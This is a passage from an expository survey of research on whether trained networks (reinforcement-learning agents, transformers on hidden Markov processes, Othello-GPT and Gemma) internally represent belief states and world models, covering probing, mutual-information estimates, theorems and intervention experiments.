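Hennig and colleagues varied the size of the networks from 2 to 100 units. Networks with only two units still predicted value accurately, but both readouts recovered the belief and the true state less well from small networks. Trained networks of every size passed the test of return times.

The researchers conclude that predicting value does not require a belief-like memory, but this conclusion applies only to beliefs that a linear readout can recover. In the odour task, the exact belief depends only on which signal came last and how long ago, because each odour or reward removes the uncertainty left over from earlier trials. Two numbers could record this, but a linear map from two numbers can reach only a flat surface in the 25-dimensional space of beliefs, so it would fit the belief poorly even if the two numbers determined it completely. The two-unit network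 may be like the agent in the two-door problem that counts how far "left" readings are ahead. Someone who knows the task could convert such a memory into a belief, but not with a weighted sum.

### Mutual information in agents that act

Lambrechts and colleagues used a measure that does not depend on the form of the readout. The *mutual information* between the memory m and the exact belief b is

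I(m; b) = Σ p(m, b) log₂ [p(m, b) ÷ (p(m) p(b))]

where the sum covers all pairs of memories and beliefs and p gives their probabilities. (For continuous quantities, an integral replaces the sum.) The mutual information is 0 if the memory reveals nothing about the belief. Each additional bit corresponds to halving the number of equally likely beliefs.

Nobody can calculate this sum for a real network, so the researchers estimated it with another neural network. This network, f, receives a memory and a belief and outputs a score. Some of the pairs come from the same history, while others combine a memory from one history with a belief from another. Training adjusts f to increase

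average of f over matched pairs − ln (average of eᶠ over mismatched pairs)

If the memory carries no information about the belief, the two kinds of pairs have the same distribution and this quantity cannot exceed 0. In general, its maximum equals the mutual information, up to a change of units, so the value f achieves is a lower bound on the mutual information, apart from sampling error.

These agents chose actions, unlike the networks in the odour task. Each learned the Q-function from rewards, using one of five types of recurrent network. In the T-Maze, an agent sees at the start whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end of a corridor. It has to walk down the corridor and turn the right way. It gains 4 points for reaching the treasure and loses 0.1 for bumping into a wall. In the Mountain Hike, the agent has to reach a summit and observes only a noisy measurement of its altitude.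 A harder version also hides which way the agent is facing. The exact belief is intractable in both versions, so Lambrechts and colleagues approximated it with a large sample of possible states.

For a corridor of length 50, the best agents reached about 6.5 bits. The maximum is log₂ 102 ≈ 6.67 bits, because an agent that always acts optimally passes through 102 states equally often. For length 100, the best agents reached about 7.0 of a possible 7.66 bits. These agents therefore kept nearly all the information about where they were and where the treasure was.

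The decision at the end of the corridor depends on only one bit from the past, the initial clue. But these agents had learned to predict future rewards, and each step of delay multiplies the value of the treasure by 0.98. From 50 steps away, the treasure is worth about 1.5 points, so the agent must know how far it has walked to predict accurately. Lambrechts and colleagues note that the Q-function generally requires a richer summary of the history than the best policy does. Agents trained to output actions directly might remember less, but the study did not test any.

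### Information and reward

Agents whose memory carried more information about the belief also tended to earn more reward. The linear correlation was 0.82 in the shorter T-Maze and between 0.53 and 0.60 in the other tests. In both deterministic mazes, no agent with less than about 5 bits of this information achieved the maximum reward. Information and reward both increase as training proceeds, so these correlations do not show that the information caused the success.

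Part of the increase could also come from the places the agent visits. An untrained agent that stays near the entrance encounters few states, so its memory has little to distinguish. As its policy improves, it sees more of the maze and the maximum possible mutual information rises. To test robustness, Lambrechts and colleagues measured the mutual information on histories produced by other policies, including an entirely random one. This test also addresses the problem, because the states a random policy visits don't depend on the agent's training. The mutual information still rose during training. It was lower for more random policies, so the memory tracked the belief best on the kind of history the agent normally had.

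The researchers then added variables that had no effect on reward, like the lamp in the corridor outside the two doors. Each variable drifted at random, and the agent received a noisy observation of it at every step. During training, the memory came to hold more information about the relevant part of the belief and less about the irrelevant part. This directly supports the argument that training on reward favours a partial belief.

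The agents kept some information about the irrelevant variables. With four such variables in the T-Maze, the memory held more information about them than about the maze, because there was much more to know about them. Both trends continued long after the agent had reached the best possible policy, so two agents that behave equally well can differ in how much of the belief their memory holds.

### Can one agent simulate the other?

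In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020), the unseen part of the environment is the rule behind each episode. For example, a network might see tosses of a coin whose bias changes between episodes. The researchers trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four *bandit* tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown average payoffs. The bandit agents learned from reward alone, while the others learned to predict the next observation. None of the networks received the bias or the payoffs as labels.

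The best possible agent is known for all of these tasks. If every bias of the coin is equally likely at the start, then after h heads and t tails the probability that the next toss is heads is

(h + 1) ÷ (h + t + 2)

After heads, tails, heads, this is 3/5. The optimal predictor needs to remember only the two counts.

The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents. But two programs can produce the same outputs in different ways, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared how the agents work internally, using the concept of *simulation* from theoretical computer science. Agent A simulates agent B if B's memory states can be translated into A's in a way that meets two conditions. First, when both agents receive the same inputs, B's translated memory must change as A's memory would. Second, A must produce the same output from the translated memory as B does from the original.

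The researchers gave the same histories to a trained agent and an optimal one, then trained a small network to map one agent's memory to the other's with the smallest squared error. They then compared the outputs. The optimal agents simulated the trained networks very well, but when the trained networks simulated the optimal agents, the outputs often differed noticeably.

Mikulik and colleagues think the reason is that the trained networks remember more than they need. "Heads, tails, heads" and "tails, heads, heads" give the same counts, so the optimal agent has the same memory after both. A trained network may have a different memory after each, because nothing in its training required it to discard the order of the tosses. A translator can map both of these memories to "two heads, one tail", but it cannot do the reverse, because it would have to map one memory to two. The translation with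 the smallest squared error would be the average of the two, which may be a memory the network never has. The failure in this direction therefore does not mean that the network has lost part of the belief.

Translating the trained agent's memory into the optimal agent's also needs a control, because in the bandit tasks this worked accurately even for an untrained network. Mikulik and colleagues suggest that a large random network gives almost every history its own pattern of activations, from which a flexible translator can compute the counts. For these tasks, the simulation test adds little to the finding that the trained agents behave optimally. A test with no trained readout, such as the return times used by Hennig and colleagues, would be more informative.

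### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

These experiments show that agents often learn belief information without labels, but not that they must. The networks in the odour task had to predict only one quantity. Hennig and colleagues point out that an exact belief is sufficient for any task in the same environment, which might matter to an animal that looks for water at one time and food at another. An agent with many possible goals might therefore need to know more about its environment than an agent with one.

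Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem about such agents in *General agents contain world models*. They use "world model" to mean an approximation, with limited error, of the transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a). This is knowledge of how actions change the true state, not a belief about what the true state currently is.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its dynamics never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
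- The agent sees the whole true state and its policy is deterministic.
- The agent accepts goals made up of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, and alternatives, such as completing one sequence or another. The *depth* n of a goal is the largest number of steps in any of its sequences.
- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. An agent with δ = 0.1 succeeds at least 90% as often as an optimal one.

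In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose pulling a lever opens a hatch with unknown probability p, and the agent can always return to the lever and try again. The researcher sets the goal "pull the lever ten times and have the hatch open at most r times, or pull it ten times and have it open more than r times". Each option requires a different first action, so the agent's first move shows which one it chose.

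If p is 0.7, the hatch opens more than six times with probability 0.65 and more than seven times with probability 0.38. An optimal agent therefore chooses "more than r" when r is 6 and "at most r" when r is 7. The researcher repeats the question for every r from 0 to 10. The value of r at which the choice switches to "at most r" is the median number of openings, which is always within one of 10p. More pulls give a more precise estimate, and repeating the procedure for other states and actions recovers all the transition probabilities.

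An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate p̂ is still limited:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For p = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.075. The same bound holds for an agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as an optimal one, if it reaches that level on goals of depth 901. Rare events are harder to recover. With δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error for an event with a probability of 0.01 can be up to 0.015, so the agent might treat the event as impossible.

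A second theorem in the same paper shows why depth matters. An agent that only has to reach a target at the next step can be optimal if it knows which action is most likely to work, without knowing how likely that is. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover even rough transition probabilities from such an agent's policy.

The researchers also tested the method on agents that violated its main assumption. They trained the agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents could handle.

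### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the whole policy, which is the rule that assigns actions to histories and goals. That rule could be an enormous table. In the lever example, the table would list "more than r" for every r up to 6 and "at most r" from 7 onwards. A researcher could infer from these entries that p is about 0.7, although the table does not contain that number and the agent never uses it to plan. A real network cannot store such a table for every goal, so it probably uses something more compact, but the theorem does not show what. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning or any other particular purpose.

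This result is still stronger than the "good regulator theorem", which Conant and Ashby published in 1970 and which is often cited as proof that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that, under that theorem, any deterministic policy counts as a model, including one that takes the same action in every state. Their own theorem recovers probabilities that can be compared with the real environment.

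Unlike probing, recovering a model from an agent's choices does not require state labels or access to the activations, and the same procedure works for every agent that meets the assumptions. However, an agent that understands its environment but plans badly may fail the competence condition, and a probe might then find knowledge that the agent's choices do not reveal.

Richens and colleagues also criticise interventions, arguing that expecting an agent to adapt sensibly to an altered representation comes close to assuming that it has a causal model. Reasoning from interventions would be circular if researchers took the sensible response for granted, but they test for it and often do not find it, as Allchin's interventions showed.

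### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments where the agent sees only part of the state.

For agents that randomise, the proof requires δ to be below 1/2. An agent that chose between the two bets by coin toss would succeed at least half as often as an optimal agent, whatever p was, and its choices would carry no information about p. When δ is below 1/2, the agent has to favour the better bet whenever the two differ enough. The researcher can then estimate p from where the agent's preference changes. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the guarantee is weaker than for deterministic agents.

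Cifuentes also found simpler goals for testing deterministic agents. The original goals combine a huge number of alternative sequences. For example, ten pulls can produce seven openings in 120 orders. The new goals have only two alternatives, such as "the hatch opens on the next three pulls" or "it stays shut on the next one". If p is 0.7, an optimal agent chooses the three openings, because their probability is 0.34 and the probability that the hatch stays shut is 0.30. If the goal requires four openings instead, their probability drops to 0.24 and the agent chooses the alternative in which the hatch stays shut. These two choices place p between about 0.68 and 0.72. With longer sequences, the error shrinks in proportion to log n ÷ n, faster than in the original theorem.

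The extension to hidden states holds even if every state produces the same observation, so that the agent can never tell where it is. It holds because the goals refer to true states and have no deadline. An agent that moves at random will eventually reach the lever and pull it as often as the goal requires, and it may achieve the goal without knowing it. Moving at random is also as good as any other strategy, since nothing the agent does changes p. The agent needs knowledge only for its first action, which selects one of the two bets.

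The agent in this proof can ignore every observation. Its choices reveal the transition probabilities, but it does not need to keep a belief about the current true state. The extension therefore does not show that an agent in a partially observable environment must track what it cannot see.

Cifuentes notes that the result may fail if the agent has to achieve its goals quickly. It does fail in some environments if the goals refer to observations instead of true states. For example, when all observations are the same, an agent can achieve every possible goal of that kind without knowing anything about the dynamics. It is an open question which transition probabilities can be recovered under such goals.

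*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) addresses memory more directly. It points out that the classical results show that an agent can act optimally by using a belief, but not that it has to. Its theorems concern agents that predict the outcomes of actions. If such an agent's average *regret* (how far it falls short of the best possible performance) is low over many predictions, its memory must distinguish histories that lead to clearly different outcomes.

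The two-door problem shows how such an argument can work. If an agent has the same memory after "left, left" as after "right, right", it must make the same bet on a door in both cases. That bet wins with a probability of 0.94 in one case and 0.06 in the other, or half the time on average, so an agent with low regret must have different memories in the two cases. It doesn't need to distinguish "left, right" from "right, left", because both leave the doors equally likely. It also doesn't need to store probabilities, since a count of its readings would be enough.

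## Transformers trained on hidden Markov processes: beliefs with a predictable geometry

An agent that learns from reward can ignore whatever doesn't affect its reward, but a network trained to predict every symbol in a sequence can ignore much less. When researchers know the process that generates the symbols, they can calculate the exact belief after every history. They can then predict, before training a network, how its activations should be arranged if they encode those beliefs.

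### Two updates in a three-state process

A *hidden Markov process* works like a POMDP without actions or rewards. Its true state changes at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. It emits a symbol at each step, and an observer sees only these symbols.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on two such processes. One, Mess3, has three states and emits the letters A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter that matches its new state (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability 0.85, and each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

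The probability of moving from state 1 to state 2 and emitting B is therefore 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.0425. These products form a transition matrix for each letter. The matrices for A and B are

| | A, to 1 | A, to 2 | A, to 3 | B, to 1 | B, to 2 | B, to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 |
| From 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 | 0.765 | 0.00375 |
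| From 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 |

Suppose the three states are equally likely at first and the observer sees an A. To update its belief by Bayes' rule, the observer weights each row of the A matrix by the old probability of that state, adds up each column and rescales the totals to sum to 1. The weights are equal here, so rescaling cancels them, and the new belief is the unweighted column sums, (0.85, 0.075, 0.075).

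If the next letter is B, the same procedure with the B matrix gives

- state 1: 0.85 × 0.0675 + 0.075 × 0.00375 + 0.075 × 0.00375 ≈ 0.058
- state 2: 0.85 × 0.0425 + 0.075 × 0.765 + 0.075 × 0.0425 ≈ 0.097
- state 3: 0.85 × 0.00375 + 0.075 × 0.00375 + 0.075 × 0.0675 ≈ 0.009

After rescaling, the belief is about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Seeing B and then A would have led to (0.59, 0.36, 0.05). The later letter counts for more because the state may have changed since the earlier one. In the two-door problem, order made no difference because the object never moved.

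### From a triangle to a fractal

Three probabilities that sum to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre for complete uncertainty. The general name for this shape is a *simplex*, which is a line segment for two states, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

Wherever the observer's belief starts in the triangle, an A moves it into a smaller triangle with corners at about (0.99, 0.005, 0.005), (0.37, 0.59, 0.03) and (0.37, 0.03, 0.59). B and C move it into similar triangles near the other two corners of the large triangle. The latest letter determines which of these three triangles contains the belief, the letter before it determines which smaller triangle inside that one, and so on. The beliefs for all possible sequences form a *fractal*, a shape that repeats its overall pattern at smaller and smaller scales.

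The shape depends only on the transition matrices and the starting belief. It is far more complicated than the process, which generates the letters with only three states. Shai and colleagues emphasise this difference between generating and predicting. An observer who knows the process perfectly still has to work out which state it is in, and may need infinitely many distinct beliefs to do so.

### Recovering the fractal from a transformer

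A transformer processes a sequence in layers. At each position, it keeps a list of numbers called the *residual stream*, and each layer adds its results to this list. Within each layer, a step called *attention* brings in information from earlier positions, and a small MLP then processes the result. The network that Shai and colleagues trained on Mess3 had four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers. It saw up to ten letters and learned only to predict the next one.

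The researchers then used linear regression to map the 64 numbers to the three probabilities of the exact belief. The resulting points formed the predicted fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02.

Several controls supported the result. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so it did not come from the architecture alone. A regression fitted on 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle, as expected when the activations carry no information about the beliefs assigned to them.

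This is a much closer fit than Hennig and colleagues found, probably because their networks had to predict only one weighted sum of the belief's probabilities. A transformer trained on Mess3 has to predict a separate probability for each letter, and those probabilities determine the whole belief.

### The same next symbol, but different futures

In Mess3, the belief can be calculated from the correct next-letter probabilities, which limits what the result can show. If b₁ is the belief in state 1, the correct probability that the next letter is A is about 0.114 + 0.659 × b₁, and the same formula holds for the other two letters with their corresponding states. A network that predicts the next letter well must therefore contain this information, so the fractal does not show that it keeps track of anything beyond the next letter.

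The second process tests this. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ, and then starts again. Two beliefs about this process can give the same probabilities for the next bit but different probabilities for the next two bits together. An observer who knows that a new group of three is about to start thinks the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and so does an observer who knows that the first bit of a group was just 0. But the second observer also knows that the next two bits will match, while the first can't tell whether they will.

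This process has five true states, and its observers can have 36 distinct beliefs. Shai and colleagues could not recover these beliefs from any single layer of the transformer, including the final one, but a regression on the activations of all the layers together recovered them well. Distances between the exact beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the recovered beliefs, while distances between next-symbol predictions explained only 31%.

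The final layer only has to produce the next prediction, so a distinction that matters later can disappear there but survive in earlier layers, where attention at later positions can still use it. However, a regression on all the layers has several times as many inputs, and the shuffling and held-out tests described above used Mess3, so overfitting is less well ruled out for the second result.

A transformer can predict well without storing beliefs in this form. A recurrent network's memory has to hold everything it will need later, but a transformer can look back at earlier positions. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the random-bit process perfectly, even though a linear map cannot recover the beliefs from it. So the linear form in the trained networks is an experimental finding about training that doesn't follow from the mathematics of prediction.

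### What a prediction made in advance adds

With an ordinary probe, a researcher can try many quantities until one gives a high score. In the Mess3 experiment, the transition matrices fixed the target for each of the 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible ten-letter sequences before training began. The regression had only 195 adjustable numbers (64 weights and a constant for each of the three probabilities). It could rotate, stretch and flatten the cloud of activations but couldn't bend it, so the fine detail of the fractal had to come from the activations.

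The regression is still a probe trained on exact beliefs, and it selected two dimensions of a 64-dimensional space because they matched the target. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the network uses the beliefs, or whether it computes them by anything like Bayes' rule.

It is unclear what the beliefs refer to, because the network is never given the states and infinitely many hidden Markov processes can generate the same symbols. Shai and colleagues answer that two histories need separate representations only if they lead to different probabilities for the future. This requirement picks out a smallest description of the process, and they expect the network to represent the beliefs defined by that description. On this account, the activations represent what the past implies about future symbols, whatever mechanism produces those symbols.

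### How attention approximates the update

Bayes' rule processes the letters in order, and each letter's effect depends on the belief before it. Attention processes all the earlier positions in parallel and adds up their contributions. In the first layer, a position can contribute only information about its own letter. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out the best such a sum could do, then looked for it in one-layer transformers trained on Mess3.

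Their formula starts with the belief before any letters. For each letter seen so far, it adds the change that this letter would cause if it were the only evidence. In one of their versions of Mess3, the process moves to each other state with probability x = 0.15 and emits the matching letter with probability 0.6. A single A changes the belief from (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), a correction of about (+0.27, −0.13, −0.13). Each further step multiplies this correction by 1 − 3x, which is 0.55 here, because the state may have changed in the meantime. For A followed by B, the sum is

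(0.33, 0.33, 0.33) + 0.55 × (0.27, −0.13, −0.13) + (−0.13, 0.27, −0.13) ≈ (0.35, 0.53, 0.13)

The exact belief is (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). Adding separate corrections gives a close approximation, but it ignores how one letter changes the meaning of the next. Over all sequences, the formula's beliefs form a different fractal from the exact beliefs.

Piotrowski and colleagues found this different fractal in the activations after attention. The MLP then warped it into an approximation of the exact fractal. The attention weights also fell with distance at about the predicted rate and hardly depended on which letters the network had seen. The researchers found the fractals with principal component analysis (PCA), which picks out the directions in which the activations vary most. This partly answers the objection to the regression, because PCA doesn't use beliefs as labels, and the fractal still made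 up a large part of the variation in the activations.

The formula also predicts that a single attention unit, called a *head*, is not enough when x is greater than 1/3. The process then changes state so often that 1 − 3x is negative, and the correction from each letter should change sign at every step. One head cannot do this because attention weights can't be negative. For x = 0.5, a transformer with one head produced the wrong shape and made worse predictions. Adding a second head solved the problem, and the two heads contributed in opposite directions.

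The account's predictions matched the network closely when the probability of emitting the matching letter was between 0.2 and 0.6, and gradually less well outside that range. The researchers could not explain why the network's representation of the letter itself had the opposite sign from the predicted one at the first two positions, and they did not derive the MLP's warping mathematically. Even so, unlike a high probe score, the work describes a method by which a network could compute beliefs and correctly predicts a case in which the method fails.

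### Several processes at once

A belief about a realistic environment would need far more numbers than a residual stream contains. If an environment has five parts, each with three possible states, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and a belief over all of them has 242 dimensions. But if the parts are independent given the observations, the probability of a combination is the product of the probabilities of its parts. A network can then store a two-dimensional belief for each part, using 10 dimensions instead of 242 without losing information.

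Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a transformer learns separate beliefs about parallel processes or one joint belief in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They ran three Mess3 processes and two of another type in parallel, and combined the five outputs into one of 432 symbols. The transformer saw only an arbitrary number for each symbol, which gave no sign that the symbol had five parts. After training, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variance in the activations. The corresponding figure is 10 dimensions for separate beliefs and 135 for a joint belief. The five beliefs also occupied nearly perpendicular directions, so a change in one would barely affect the others.

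The researchers then replaced some of the symbols with random ones, which made separate beliefs inadequate. An observer can't tell which symbols are random, so a symbol that looks implausible for one process becomes weaker evidence about all the others. This links the five beliefs, so keeping them separate discards useful information. The transformers nevertheless settled on about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With a high rate of random symbols, they later used more dimensions and predicted better. When 20% of the symbols were random, they stayed close to the separate form. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers are biased towards representing parts separately, even when this makes their predictions less accurate. Recurrent networks showed a similar but less consistent preference.

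In these experiments, counting dimensions cannot distinguish a belief from a next-symbol prediction, because each belief about a process corresponds to exactly one set of probabilities for its next output. The form of the output may also contribute to the bias. A transformer computes its scores on a logarithmic scale, where the product of five probabilities becomes a sum, so five separate sets of directions are convenient for computing the output.

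### Two processes that affect each other

In the experiments so far, the beliefs were about processes that ran by themselves. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, connected two processes so that each one's output influenced the other. One was a version of Mess3 that switched between two settings depending on the other process's latest symbol. The other had two states and switched among three settings depending on Mess3's latest symbol. A transformer saw both outputs and learned to predict the next pair of symbols.

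The researchers proved that if the beliefs about the two processes start out independent, they remain independent for an observer who sees everything the processes exchange. The full belief therefore splits into two beliefs, one about each process. Linear probes on the trained transformer's last layer recovered each belief with an R² of at least 0.992 on held-out sequences.

A second arrangement, with the roles of the processes swapped, shows why that number should be compared with a baseline. Probes on the untrained transformer already reached an R² of at least 0.83, probably because its activations carried traces of recent symbols, as in untrained recurrent networks. Training raised the R² to at least 0.998, reducing the unexplained share of the variance from as much as 17% to at most 0.2%. Probes trained on beliefs from shuffled sequences explained almost none of the variance.

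Ehrlich and colleagues also intervened on the beliefs by replacing the representation of one process's belief with that from another sequence, while leaving the other process's belief unchanged. This closed about 98% of the gap between the transformer's original output and the exact prediction for the new combination of beliefs. When they moved the belief only partway, the output also moved partway, by about the right amount.

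To make this work, the researchers had to fit a map from beliefs to activations instead of reversing their probes, because the probes sometimes relied on directions that closely tracked the belief but had little effect on the output. A direction that can be used to read a belief therefore can't always be used to change it.

The intervention failed with a different partner process. In one such case, it closed 69% of the gap for one belief, but changing the other belief left the output further from the target than making no change. The researchers do not know why. They intervened in the last layer, where only a normalisation step and the output step remain, so the successful cases show that the output depends on the belief, but not that earlier layers use it in their computations.

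Separate beliefs are possible here only because the observer sees both outputs, and an observer who sees less may need a more complicated belief. In another experiment, Ehrlich and colleagues hid the output of one process, so the observer had to guess what its partner had received. The exact belief then linked the states of the two processes, and the number of dimensions needed for 95% of its variance rose from 8 to about 22. The transformers also used more dimensions, going from 16 to 27 on average, with wide variation between runs.

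The separation also doesn't prove that the data came from two agents. Ehrlich and colleagues show that any pair of output sequences can be described as two agents responding to each other, though the description may not be simple.

### Looking for simplices in a language model

Nobody has a transition matrix for English, so researchers can't calculate the exact belief that a language model should hold. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) instead searched Google's openly available model Gemma-2-9B for simplex shapes, without specifying in advance what they would represent.

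A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Levinson used an existing autoencoder with 16,384 features for layer 20 of Gemma and grouped features that shared a low-dimensional space. Levinson then used another network to try to describe each group's activity as a weighted average of a few extreme points, the corners of a possible simplex. Thirteen groups with three or four corners passed this screening. Levinson also formed random groups of the same sizes, and three of those passed.

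A group of features can resemble a simplex without representing a belief. For example, three features might each respond to a different kind of text and together cover a triangle. In that case, the best single feature should predict the next word about as well as the position in the triangle. If the model represents a mixture of possibilities, the position should predict better. The position predicted better for five of the thirteen groups, either near the corners or in the interior, and for none of the three random groups.

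With only three random groups, this contrast is weak evidence. If random groups were just as likely to pass as real ones, all five that passed would still be among the thirteen real groups about 29% of the time. The test also compares a single feature with a position, which has at least two independent numbers and draws on the whole group. Levinson acknowledges that one of the strongest groups, with 26 features, may predict well because it combines several overlapping distinctions.

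The group with the best combined evidence had six features, and its corners seemed to represent text in the third, first and second person. Levinson shifted Gemma's activations towards each corner, and another language model judged whether the resulting text matched that corner's description. This group scored highest, at 0.419, but one of the random groups scored 0.358. The "second person" corner was hard to recognise even in unaltered text. Inside the triangle, where the model would be uncertain, position was a worse predictor than the best single feature. A belief should be most informative there, so this group may represent distinct types of text rather than degrees of confidence between them.

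Levinson had tested the search on a small transformer trained on five parallel processes, where the exact beliefs were known. Without labels, the search partially recovered all five, with R² values from 0.31 to 0.89. The Gemma results can't be checked this way because nobody knows the true state behind each passage or even what the possible states are. Levinson calls the findings preliminary and proposes building text datasets in which the correct position in a simplex is known.

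## Othello and poker: when a decoded state counts as a world model

In the board game Othello, unlike in English text, researchers always know the true state because the moves so far determine the whole board. The exact belief puts probability 1 on a single position, but a network that reads only the moves still has to work out that position. Researchers have therefore used Othello to study when information that a probe can decode amounts to a world model.

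### A network that read only moves

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. All the trapped discs then change colour, so a move affects more squares than the one used to name it.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move. Each game was a list of symbols, each standing for one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc, and nothing in the input showed which squares were neighbours. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games.

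After training on random games, the network's most probable move was illegal in only 0.01% of cases. The figure was 5.17% after training on championship games and 93.29% before any training. To test for memorisation, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it. A network trained on the remaining games still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

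The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table shows the lowest error rate in any layer.

| Network | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

An MLP is flexible enough to compute some of the board from traces of the moves. But if that explained the 1.7%, the MLP should also have done well on the untrained network, where it barely beat the linear probe.

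### Changing the colour of one disc

To find out whether the network used this board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed a disc's colour in the activations while leaving the list of moves alone. Their probe was an MLP, so it gave them no single direction to shift along. They changed the activations x in small steps instead:

x′ = x − α × ∂L/∂x

Here L is the probe's log loss for the altered board and α is the step size. The update works like a step in training a probe, except that it changes the activations and keeps the probe's weights fixed. The researchers repeated the edit in each of the last five layers. In one example, after they edited a single layer, the probe on the next layer gave the original colour again.

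Changing a disc's colour changes which moves are legal. The researchers compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's N most probable moves and counted the wrong inclusions and omissions. Across 1,000 positions, the average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Each wrong inclusion also causes an omission, so a position with any error has at least two, and an average of 0.12 means that at most 6% of the positions had any. In a second set, where no legal game could reach the altered boards, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

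The predictions therefore changed to the specific moves that the altered board implied. Checking for this is a stricter test than the one Zhang applied to IRIS.

### Mine and theirs

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict whether each disc was black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). These probes were 90.9% accurate in the first layer and 99.6% accurate in the seventh, while linear probes for black and white never exceeded 75.0%.

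A disc is "mine" if it has the colour of the player about to move. A network that stores whether each disc is "mine" and whose turn it is has enough information to determine the disc's colour. But a linear probe can't recover the colour from these two facts, because "mine" means black on black's turn and white on white's. The error rates fit this explanation. On average, about 47% of the squares hold a disc, so a probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong on about 23.5% of squares, close to the error rate of the linear probes for black and white.

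Othello's rules are the same for both players, so a network that represents discs as "mine" and "theirs" needs only one set of rules. Nanda and colleagues warn researchers against projecting their own preconceptions onto a network. A failed probe may show only that the researcher chose the wrong variable.

The linear form also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" at every layer. Changing a disc's owner this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

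But Nanda and colleagues also found that the board did not explain everything the network did. They compared the first layer where the probe identified all 64 squares correctly with the first layer where the network identified all the legal moves correctly. From about the middle of the game, the network often got the moves right at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. When few squares are empty, most are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. The network still used the board in these positions, since interventions after move 30 reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network computes legal moves in several ways at once.

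The board can be decoded from more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report recovering the board layout with up to 99% accuracy and finding similar board features across the models.

### Three conditions for a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition of a world model that experiments can test. They divide the network into a part that turns the input into activations and a part that turns the activations into the output. The activations contain a world model if a simple function of them matches a simple description of the world. In Othello, the function is the probe and the description lists the contents of the 64 squares. Researchers have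 to decide in advance what counts as simple (linear functions, for example), because a sufficiently complicated function could compute the board itself.

The definition concerns what the network contains, not how well it performs. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that a program could predict tic-tac-toe positions perfectly from a lookup table, but that calling the table a model of the game would not be helpful. Their definition also leaves out how actions change the state, so it is weaker than the one behind the theorems about general agents. They add three conditions to exclude trivial cases.

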